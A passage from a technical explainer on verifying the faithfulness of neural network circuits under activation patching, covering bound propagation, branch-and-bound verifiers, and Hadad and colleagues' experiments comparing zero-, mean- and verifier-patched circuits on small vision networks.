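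Setting all four units to zero leaves the output unchanged, so the circuit appears perfectly faithful. Mean patching gives the same result if the units have equal means.

At a radius of 0.02, each activation can be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07. If the units with positive weights rise to 0.07 and the others fall to 0.03, the output becomes

$$8(0.07) - 8(0.03) + 8(0.07) - 8(0.03) = 0.64$$

With the tolerance still at 0.5, the circuit is not patching-robust. Zeroing moves each unit by 0.05, more than the 0.02 this domain allows, but it moves them all in the same direction, so the effects cancel.

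Greedy removal can produce this situation. If the search patches with zeros and tries the four units in the order given, the change in output after each removal is 0.4, 0, 0.4, and 0. The change never exceeds 0.5, so the search removes all four units. With the range test, the largest possible change after each removal is 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, and 0.64, so the search keeps the last unit because 0.64 exceeds 0.5.

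This example is also invented, and it shows only that such failures are possible. Finding out how often they occur in trained networks requires experiments.

### Why sampling the domain is not enough

A researcher could look for the failure by drawing random inputs from the domain. In the four-unit example, the output moves by more than 0.5 only if all four activations are far from 0.05 in the right directions. If the activations are independent and evenly spread over their ranges, the output moves that much for about 0.3% of inputs. A test with 100 random inputs would miss the failure about three times out of four.

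The worst result from a large sample is still more informative than the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reported the worst case for three published circuits in language models. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 task prompts with each of 1,000 control prompts, used resample patching on all million pairs, and measured the KL divergence from the full model.

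| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement values from the same control prompt, which contains an argument called `file`. In those pairs, the circuit tended to predict `file`, although the word did not appear in the original prompt.

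uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile. With 1,736 independent pairs, for example, they can give an upper bound on the 99th percentile that holds with 99% probability. This kind of bound allows for a small share of worse cases. The four-unit circuit would probably pass such a test, because its failures make up less than 1% of the domain.

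A researcher may reasonably ignore those rare cases when describing how a circuit usually behaves, but not when claiming that the circuit is patching-robust.

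## How is robustness over a continuous patching domain proved?

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit is patching-robust by expressing the definition in a form that an existing verifier can check. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier computes bounds on the larger network's output that hold for every input in the patching domain.

### The verification problem

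A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its input, and a condition on its output that describes a failure. The verifier checks whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. For patching robustness, the input condition is that *z* lies in the patching domain, and a failure is a patched output more than δ above or below the full network's output on *x*.

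As the four-unit example showed, a circuit can pass on every sampled input and still not be robust. A single failing input disproves robustness, and anyone can check it by running the network.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe SobolBox, an entrant that relies on sampling. It runs the network on well-spread inputs, then uses optimisation to look for more extreme outputs. The resulting range may be too narrow but not too wide, because it contains only outputs the tool has found, so its developer calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition also includes problems with deliberately hidden failures that standard search methods struggle to find.

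A verifier computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output, though it may be wider than the true range of outputs. If the computed range contains no failure, then no input in the domain causes one.

### Joining the network and the circuit

Patching robustness involves two runs, one on *x* and one on *z*. Hadad and colleagues combine them into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding:

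1. Take a full copy of the network, the patching branch, and let its input *z* vary over the patching domain.
2. Take a second copy, the circuit branch, and fix its input at *x*.
3. At each component of the complement in the circuit branch, discard the output and wire in the output of the same component in the patching branch.
4. Run the original network on *x* to get the reference output, and ask the verifier whether the circuit branch's output can differ from it by more than δ.

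(In practice, they let *x* vary by 0.00001 to keep the verifier numerically stable.)

For the three-unit network and the circuit $\{h_1\}$, the combined network computes

$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) + 3 + \text{ReLU}(z_2) = 5 + \text{ReLU}(z_2)$$

because $x_1$ is fixed at 1. At a radius of 0.2, $z_2$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, so the output is between 5.2 and 5.6. The reference output is 5.4, so the circuit is within the tolerance of 0.5 for every *z* in the domain.

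The wiring ensures that all the replacement values come from the same *z*, as the definition requires.

To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues feed the same varying input to the full network and the circuit, and set the complement in the circuit copy to constants. To prove both kinds of robustness at once, they need three branches:

| Branch | Input | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | *z′*, from the patching domain | Activations for the complement |
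| Full network | *z*, from the input domain | The reference output |
| Circuit | The same *z* | The output to compare |

The extra copy is necessary because the reference output now changes with *z*, so nobody can compute it in advance.

Joining the copies also avoids a limit of the standard file format for verification problems. The first version of the format could not express properties that involve several runs of a network. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can express them.

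### Bound propagation

Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. It combines bound propagation, which computes limits on the output, with branch-and-bound, which tightens them. Suppose the complement contains two identical units that both compute ReLU(*z*), and the output subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z), \qquad -1 \le z \le 1$$

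The difference is always 0, but a verifier that handles the two units separately has to prove this.

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which stores only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. Each ReLU here is between 0 and 1, so the difference is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These limits are correct but very loose, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units having the same input *z*.

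Linear bounds preserve some of this connection by expressing each unit's limits in terms of *z*. If the input to a ReLU is between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper limit is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower limit is a line through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. (This α is not the set of replacement values.) In the example, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so the upper limit is (*z* + 1)/2. Using the upper limit for the first unit and the lower limit for the second gives

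$$\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{z+1}{2} - \alpha z \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{2} - \alpha\right) z$$

With a slope of 0 or 1, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With a slope of 1/2, *z* cancels out and the bound is 0.5. Swapping the units in the same argument shows that the difference is at least −0.5. The α in the verifier's name refers to searching for good slopes by gradient ascent.

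In a deeper network, CROWN applies this idea one layer at a time, starting from the output. It replaces each layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before, until the bound on the output depends only on the network's input (*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, 2024). The maximum of a linear function over the domain is easy to find, because it occurs with each coordinate at one end of its range. But the algorithm needs limits *l* and *u* for every ReLU, and loose limits make the final bound looser.

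### Branch-and-bound

A bound of 0.5 would not prove that the difference is within a tolerance of 0.1. Branch-and-bound divides the problem into smaller cases and computes new bounds for each. Splitting the example at *z* = 0 gives two cases:

- If *z* is between −1 and 0, both units output 0, and the difference is 0.
- If *z* is between 0 and 1, both units output *z*, and the difference is *z* − *z* = 0.

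Together, these prove that the difference is 0 over the whole domain. One split is enough because linear bounds are exact when a ReLU is always off or always on. Interval arithmetic would still give limits of −1 and 1 for the second case, and would have to divide that case into ten pieces to prove a bound of 0.1.

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier splits the input domain along the coordinate that seems most likely to improve the bound, and it can process tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

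Splitting input ranges is practical when few inputs vary. For an image of 784 pixels, halving the range of every pixel once would create 2^784 pieces. Verifiers can instead split on individual ReLU units, with one case for "on" and another for "off". The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for including these conditions in the linear bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a recent addition that reduces the number of cases by removing parts of the domain that cannot contain a failure.

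The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much branch-and-bound helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a failure by gradient descent and then tries CROWN with optimised slopes, but never splits the problem.

| Verifier | Failures found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many failures as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. It ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the gap.

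### Proved, refuted or timed out

A query to the verifier can end in three ways. If the bounds exclude a failure in every case, the verifier has proved the property. If the verifier finds an input that causes a failure, it has refuted the property. If it reaches the time limit first, the result is unknown.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) points out that bound propagation never proves a false claim but can fail to prove a true one. A timeout is therefore not evidence of a failure. Because proofs can fail in this way, the paper reports both the largest radius at which it has a proof of each claim and the smallest radius at which an attack finds a failure. The true limit is between them, and a wide gap means that the bounds or the attack is weak.

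Proofs also depend on the verifier working correctly. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from another leading tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. They hope to eventually require proofs that others can check. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their calculations. A result very close to the tolerance may therefore change with the software that runs the network.

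### The cost of greedy removal with a verifier

Hadad and colleagues find a patching-robust circuit by greedy removal, using the verifier to test faithfulness. For each component, they build the combined network for the circuit without it and remove the component only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit is robust. If the query times out, they have to keep the component to preserve the guarantee.

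The final circuit is therefore robust even if some queries timed out, but it may include components that could have been removed with a faster computer or a longer time limit. Timeouts also weaken the guarantee that repeated passes leave only necessary components, since some may remain only because their queries timed out.

Greedy removal needs at least one query per component. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds of branch-and-bound. Their largest search covered 72 convolutional filters in a network that classifies small photographs, so branch-and-bound could take up to 54 minutes with one query per filter. They also required each circuit to work for three reference images, which can multiply the work. With zero or mean patching, the whole search takes less than a second on average.

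Binary search needs far fewer queries. It orders the components and tests whether the first half can be removed. It then tries removing more if the test succeeds or fewer if it fails, halving the remaining range each time. With 72 filters, this takes about seven queries. The resulting circuit is robust but may contain many unnecessary components, because the search shows only that the next component in the order cannot also be removed.

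### Why exact verification is hard

Once a verifier has decided whether every ReLU is on or off, the network is linear and the problem is easy to solve. With *n* undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2^*n* combinations to check. Better bounds rule out many of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time on every network.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. This means a fast method for every such network would also give a fast method for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

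A small network can represent such a list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

$$\text{ReLU}(x_C - x_A - x_B)$$

outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. The sum of these units over all clauses is 0 exactly when every clause is true. The network also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, which it can do by computing $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for each input. This is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Deciding whether both totals can be 0 at the same time is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

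Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark built this way, with up to 100 variables and known answers, to test verifiers for errors. Proving patching robustness is no easier in the worst case, because for the empty circuit it is the ordinary problem of proving how far the network's own output can move. Many trained networks are much easier to verify than the worst case.

### What verifiers can handle

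The 2026 competition included networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

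α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. This share depends heavily on which problems researchers submitted, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, for example.

Convolutional networks with a few million parameters or fewer can still be difficult to verify. In a larger test of six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The timeout rate for the worst network was 14%.

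Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations by each other and then applies softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these two operations as the main additional difficulty. Softmax and layer normalisation, which rescales activations, involve exponentials or division, so a verifier limited to linear arithmetic cannot represent them exactly. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their developers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation.

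In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved properties of attention in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They let the word vectors vary within a small radius and tried to prove that a head would always give the most attention to the same word. They tested two heads in the first layer that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated names. At a radius of 0.0005, they could prove that the top word stayed the same on all 60 IOI prompts for one head, but on only 1.7% for the other. At 0.002, they could not prove it for either head on any prompt. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word.

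These results concern where a head attends, not whether a patched model gives the same output. Zhang and colleagues also report certificates for the output of GPT-2 small. Like their results for later layers, these certificates depend on an error estimated from sampled inputs and multiplied by a safety factor. The researchers found no counterexamples, but a sampled estimate doesn't give the same guarantee as a bound that covers every input.

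Even if a verifier could handle patched runs of GPT-2 small, greedy removal on one prompt would take up to 17 days, with one 45-second query for each of the model's roughly 32,000 edges.

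## How robust are zero-patched and mean-patched circuits when the domain is widened?

Circuits found by zero patching or mean patching often fail when the replacement values can vary over even a small continuous domain. Hadad and colleagues tested such circuits in four small vision networks. Depending on the network and the replacement value, 33–63% of the circuits stayed within the tolerance for every reachable set of activations. They also tried a domain five times as wide in two of the networks, and almost none of the circuits stayed within the tolerance there.

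### The networks and the test

Three of the networks come from earlier research on verification and explanation. Hadad and colleagues trained the fourth, for MNIST, themselves.

| Dataset | Images | Components | Radius (ε) | Tolerance (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 72 filters | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 0.5 |
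| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | 48 filters | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| TaxiNet | Synthetic views of a runway | 8 filters | 0.01 | 0.92 |

One table in the paper lists 31 neurons for MNIST, but the layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34. The TaxiNet network outputs a single number for controlling an aircraft on the ground, and the tolerance of 0.92 is about as large as its typical error. For the other networks, the tolerance applies to the logit of the correct class. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.01 lets each pixel change by about 2.5 of its 256 brightness levels.

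The experiment had three steps:

1. Choose three test images of the same class that the network classifies correctly. For TaxiNet, choose three images on which the network's error is below 0.2.
2. Run greedy removal on this group three times: with zeros, with means, and with a verifier that checks the whole patching domain. With zeros or means, the circuit only has to stay within the tolerance on the three images themselves.
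3. Use the verifier to test the zero-patched and mean-patched circuits over the neighbourhoods of all three images.

Hadad and colleagues did this for 100 groups per dataset, except for GTSRB, where they used 129, three for each class of sign. They computed the means from 100 random training images, which for GTSRB is only two or three per class. They limited each query to 45 seconds, but allowed 120 seconds for the final checks on CIFAR-10.

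### How many circuits passed

The table gives the share of circuits that the verifier proved robust, with standard errors. The last column is the share of groups for which a final check timed out.

| Dataset | Zeros | Means | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% ± 6.0 | 33.3% ± 5.7 | 31% |
| MNIST | 58.0% ± 5.3 | 55.7% ± 5.3 | 12% |
| GTSRB | 38.0% ± 4.4 | 40.5% ± 4.5 | 6.2% |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% ± 5.0 | 63.3% ± 4.9 | 2% |

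The rows can't be used to rank the networks, because each network has its own radius and tolerance. A circuit counts as failing if it fails on any one of its three images. If the images failed independently, a 58% pass rate for a group of three would correspond to about 83% for a single image.

Neither zero patching nor mean patching does consistently better. The largest gap, 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10, is about 1.6 standard errors, but this calculation treats the two sets of circuits as independent even though both come from the same images. A group-by-group comparison might be more conclusive, but it can't be made from the published averages.

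Timeouts add more uncertainty to the percentages. Hadad and colleagues excluded a group if the check on either its zero-patched or mean-patched circuit timed out. On CIFAR-10, this left 69 groups, and the percentages correspond to 32 and 23 robust circuits. The 31 excluded groups are probably not typical, because showing that a circuit is robust requires a proof over the whole domain, so robust circuits may be more likely to time out.

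The CIFAR-10 figures would be 63% for zero patching and 54% for mean patching if every circuit in the excluded groups were robust, and 32% and 23% if none were. These ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which method gives more robust circuits on CIFAR-10.

The failures are more certain, because even if every excluded circuit is counted as robust, between 36% (TaxiNet with means) and 58% (GTSRB with zeros) of the circuits failed. Many of the circuits found with either value therefore depended on the components outside them staying close to their normal activations or to the constants used in the search.

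The failures occur because the complement passes small changes in the image on to the output, not because of the error that zeros or means cause on the reference image. The search can miss this when the effects of removed components cancel out, as in the four-unit example. Hadad and colleagues do not analyse the individual failures, so how often such cancellation happens is unknown.

The networks themselves may also be sensitive to small changes. A tolerance of 0.1 on a logit is strict for CIFAR-10, especially with the largest radius of the four. Without results for the empty circuit, it is hard to tell whether a circuit omits something important or the network's output changes easily.

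### What the verified search adds

The greedy search that uses the verifier produced circuits of similar size but took far longer. The numbers of components below are averages.

| Dataset | Zeros | Means | Verified | Average time for the verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (72 filters) | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| MNIST (34 neurons) | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (48 filters) | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
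| TaxiNet (8 filters) | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits are robust because the search accepts only removals that the verifier has proved safe. The experiment could still have shown that such circuits need many more components or that the search takes too long to be usable, but neither happened at these settings.

However, the circuits are not very sparse. On CIFAR-10, all three searches kept about 90% of the filters, so the patch replaced only seven or eight, yet more than half of the circuits still failed. On MNIST, nine of the ten output neurons cannot affect the correct class's logit, which leaves 25 of the 34 neurons that can. A circuit of 20 neurons therefore contains most of those 25.

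Timeouts may also have made some verified circuits larger than necessary. The verified search on CIFAR-10 averaged about 75 seconds per filter, while many proofs on simple networks finish almost immediately, which suggests that a good number of queries were difficult.

The comparison also favours the verified search because that search uses the same criterion as the final test, as the counterfactual search did in *MIB*. Greedy removal with activations from a few random images in the same neighbourhood would be a more informative baseline, and almost as fast as using zeros. If its circuits usually passed the test, most of the verified search's benefit would come from using suitable replacement values, and the proof would be needed only to rule out rare failures.

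Hadad and colleagues also don't report how the verified circuits perform under zero or mean patching. Their results show that zero-patched and mean-patched circuits often fail when tested over the domain, but not that the verified circuits are better by every standard, since zeros and means may lie outside the domain.

### Narrower and wider domains

Hadad and colleagues repeated the experiment with different radii for MNIST and TaxiNet but the same tolerance. The last three columns give the average number of components.

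| Dataset | Radius | Zeros robust | Means robust | Size, zeros | Size, means | Size, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.9 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| MNIST | 0.009 | 65.9% | 64.8% | 19.9 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 19.8 | 19.1 | 23.2 |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 93.0% | 100% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.008 | 62.0% | 77.0% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
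| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| TaxiNet | 0.03 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| TaxiNet | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Searches with zeros and means do not use the radius, so each row tests essentially the same circuits over a larger domain. Each larger domain includes all the replacement values of the smaller one, so the true share of robust circuits cannot rise, and the informative result is how fast it falls. On MNIST, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the failure rate from 13% to 42% for zeros and from 7% to 44% for means. At 0.05, only one circuit of each kind passed.

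These figures do not support the paper's statement that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the faithfulness of circuits from standard methods. At a radius of 0.005, most circuits passed on both datasets, including every mean-patched circuit on TaxiNet, and at a small enough radius every circuit passes.

The verified circuits grow with the radius, so they can be smaller or larger than the circuits found with fixed values. On MNIST, they average 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005, compared with 19–20 for the fixed-value circuits. The range test is easier to pass than the fixed-value test at this radius because the complement's activations stay close to normal. At 0.05, the verified circuits average 23.2 neurons, nearly all of the 25 that can affect the score.

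Robust circuits are therefore of comparable size at the radii in the main experiment, but not in general. A researcher could choose a small radius to get small certified circuits, or a large one to show that fixed values are unreliable. Reporting several radii shows how the result depends on the radius. Hadad and colleagues do this for these two datasets, but they give patching results at only one radius for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

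On TaxiNet, mean patching did better than zero patching at every radius until both reached 0%, and the mean-patched circuits were also slightly smaller. The repeated advantage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results at each radius come from the same circuits. The network also has only eight filters, and neither method had a consistent advantage on MNIST.

### Changing the tolerance

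For circuits found with fixed values, a larger tolerance makes the final test easier to pass because it allows a larger change in output. But it also causes the search to remove more components, which leaves more of the network outside the circuit to disturb the output. The table gives results at a radius of 0.01.

| Dataset | Tolerance | Zeros robust | Means robust | Size, zeros | Size, means | Size, verified |
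|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 48.6% | 52.8% | 21.4 | 21.2 | 19.4 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 61.2% | 66.3% | 16.9 | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| TaxiNet | 0.5 | 74.0% | 80.0% | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| TaxiNet | 0.8 | 57.1% | 61.2% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| TaxiNet | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| TaxiNet | 1.2 | 46.9% | 58.2% | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

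On TaxiNet, circuits generally became less robust, and so harder to certify, as the tolerance rose. The additional removals seem to have mattered more than the looser tolerance.

On MNIST, robustness appears to rise with the tolerance, but timeouts could explain this. The percentages at a tolerance of 0.25 correspond to 35 and 38 robust circuits out of 72, so 28 of the 100 groups dropped out. If all the circuits in those groups were robust, the shares would be 63% and 66%, about the same as at a tolerance of 1.0.

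### Moving the input while the zeros stay fixed

Hadad and colleagues also tested input robustness, in which the image varies and the replacement values stay fixed. They patched with zeros in all these experiments, so the results don't show how mean-patched circuits would perform. One search checked only the three images in each group, and the other used the verifier to cover their neighbourhoods.

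| Dataset | Radius | Tolerance | Robust, checking three images | Size, checking three images | Size, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 2.0 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Timeouts affected these results less, with rates of 1–5%. As before, the verified circuits are 100% robust by construction.

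Most of these settings differ from those of the patching experiment. Hadad and colleagues generally used larger radii there, to reflect how much internal activations can vary. In a few cases the radius and tolerance match, and the average sizes suggest that the searches with zeros found nearly the same circuits:

| Dataset | Radius | Tolerance | Input-robust | Patching-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
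| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 58.0% |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 2.0% | 57.1% |

In each case, far fewer circuits survive changes to the input than survive changes to the replacement values. A likely reason is that the input test usually starts closer to the error limit. On the reference image, the patching test starts with zero error, while the input test starts with the error caused by zeroing the complement. Greedy removal tends to use up most of the tolerance before it stops, so even a small additional error can exceed the limit.

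In every setting that Hadad and colleagues report, circuits verified for input robustness are larger on average than those found by checking three images. Both searches patch with zeros, and the neighbourhood includes the reference image, so a circuit verified for input robustness has to pass the ordinary test and many others. With patching robustness, zero may not be reachable from the domain, so a verified circuit doesn't necessarily have to pass the ordinary test and can be smaller.

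Circuits from the ordinary search were also less often robust at larger radii. On MNIST, with a tolerance of 2.0, the share that were robust fell from 46.0% at a radius of 0.005 to 0% at 0.05. On TaxiNet, it fell from 62.2% at 0.001 to 2.0% at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 73.7% at 0.007 to 46.5% at 0.015.

At a radius of 0.05, the verified MNIST circuits had 28.8 neurons on average, but only 25 neurons can affect the correct class's logit. The search must therefore have kept some outputs that don't affect the test. Removing one of these outputs leaves the correct logit unchanged, but the verifier apparently could not prove this in time. The simplest example of this difficulty is proving that ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(*z*) is zero. So the verified circuits grow with the radius partly because of the verifier's limits.

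### What the additional components do

Hadad and colleagues compared the components of the two kinds of MNIST circuits from the input experiment. At a radius of 0.005, the verified circuit included an average of 2.6 neurons that weren't in the ordinary circuit and left out 0.7 that were. At 0.05, these numbers were 16.1 and 0.1. The verified circuits thus contain almost all of the ordinary ones and add more neurons as the radius grows, though timeouts presumably account for some of the additions at the largest radius. Hadad and colleagues don't report this comparison for the patching experiment, so it isn't clear whether the smaller verified circuits there are mostly subsets of the zero-patched ones.

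They also looked at individual circuits. For a picture of a bird, the verified circuit kept a first-layer filter that the ordinary circuit had removed. The picture was altered mostly below the bird, and this was the only one of the circuit's four first-layer filters with strong positive activations there. They suggest that the filter may help stabilise the signal.

For a traffic sign, they used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that most influence a class score. The map for a verified circuit with 26 filters resembled the full network's map more closely than the map for an ordinary circuit with 35 filters did, and it barely changed when they altered the image. They selected examples in which the ordinary circuit had failed and the verified one had passed, and they describe the comparison as informal. The comparison offers a possible explanation of what the additional components do, but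 it doesn't show that the explanation holds for other circuits.

### The choice of output measure

Hadad and colleagues repeated the input-robustness experiment on MNIST with two other definitions of faithfulness. One requires the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin. The other requires every logit to stay within 4.0 of its value in the full network.

| Requirement | Robust, checking three images | Size, checking three images | Size, verified |
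|---|---|---|---|
| Correct logit within 2.0 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Half the margin over the runner-up | 73.0% | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| Every logit within 4.0 | 6.0% | 25.6 | 28.1 |

The ordinary search produced a much larger share of robust circuits when they only had to preserve the margin. These circuits were also less than half the size of those that had to preserve the correct logit. A circuit can therefore fail the main test even though the network still gives the right answer by a wide margin. Whether this matters depends on whether the circuit is meant to explain the classification or the exact score. The patching results use only the score, so they may overstate how often a zero-patched or mean-patched circuit would lead to a different answer.

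### Later work

By early October 2026, no one appeared to have independently replicated these experiments or published a detailed criticism of them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) mentions that work of this kind still uses small models and that a certificate doesn't identify a unique correct circuit. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge the limit on model size and expect their method to scale to larger networks as verifiers improve.

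Other recent work on guarantees for circuits addresses different questions. *Certified Circuits* runs an existing search on random subsets of the data and certifies whether its decisions to include components are stable. A circuit could pass this test and still fail when the replacement values change. Zhang and colleagues extend their attention guarantees to groups of heads in GPT-2 small. At a radius of 0.0005, they could prove on only 1 of 60 prompts that both heads that detect repeated names would keep their top word. They could prove this on all 60 prompts for another pair of heads in the same layer.

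Some researchers change the model or its explanation to make verification easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes normalisation from a model the size of GPT-2 after training and replaces selected attention heads with short programs. It then verifies a three-edge circuit that closes quotation marks, over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. This is a guarantee for a language model, but it covers only those prompts and the altered model.

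Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with a loss that penalises the error a verifier cannot rule out. This reduced the certified error by about 90%. However, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features on a sentence would remain among the most active when words changed. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which predicts a different next word for 21% of the sentences when a single word is replaced with a synonym. In the vision networks, too, a circuit's failure may reflect the sensitivity of the full network as well as the choice between zeros and means.

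## Can a fixed replacement value make the search keep unnecessary components?

Yes, greedy removal can keep two components that cancel each other out, even when the network would work equally well without the pair. This happens with both zero and mean patching. It can also happen when the replacement values range over a whole domain, unless the reachable activations meet a condition that real networks rarely satisfy.

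### Two units that cancel out

Hadad and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that has one input and three hidden units:

$$v_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad v_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad v_3 = x, \quad \text{output} = v_1 - v_2 + v_3$$

For *x* between 0 and 1, the first two units cancel and the output is *x*. Suppose a circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs exactly *x* for every input in this range. If the inputs are evenly spread, each unit has a mean of 0.5. The table gives the output after each removal.

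| Units removed | With zeros | With means |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $v_2$ | 2*x* | 2*x* − 0.5 |
| $v_3$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | *x* | *x* |

No single removal preserves the output, so greedy removal returns all three units, whatever order it tries them in and however often it repeats the loop. Yet $v_3$ alone is faithful. (So is $v_1$ alone, because ReLU(*x*) equals *x* in this range.)

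At any tolerance below 0.5, the search cannot remove any of the three units with a fixed replacement value, even the constants that optimal ablation would find. Fixing $v_1$ at *c* makes the output *c* on every input, which is off by at least 0.5 for some input from 0 to 1. Fixing either of the other two units has the same effect.

The search can keep arbitrarily many unnecessary components. Hadad and colleagues add more cancelling pairs to the network. With *m* pairs, greedy removal keeps all 2*m* + 1 units, although one is enough.

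A search that adds components can avoid this problem. *LAWFUL* starts from an empty circuit, repeatedly adds the component that most improves faithfulness, and then prunes. In the example, the first component it adds would already make the circuit faithful. But the pruning step still removes components one at a time, so the paper claims only that no single remaining component is removable, which leaves open whether a group could be removed together.

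### Four kinds of minimal circuit

"Unnecessary" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality. The weakest, quasi-minimality, comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A network of six units, each with an output of 0 or 1, shows the differences:

$$u_1 = x_2, \quad u_2 = u_3 = x_1, \quad u_4 = u_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad u_6 = 0$$

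The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six units with the same operation, so its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Identical units cancel in pairs, so the output equals $x_2$. The examples below use zero patching.

| Kind | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks faithfulness | All six units |
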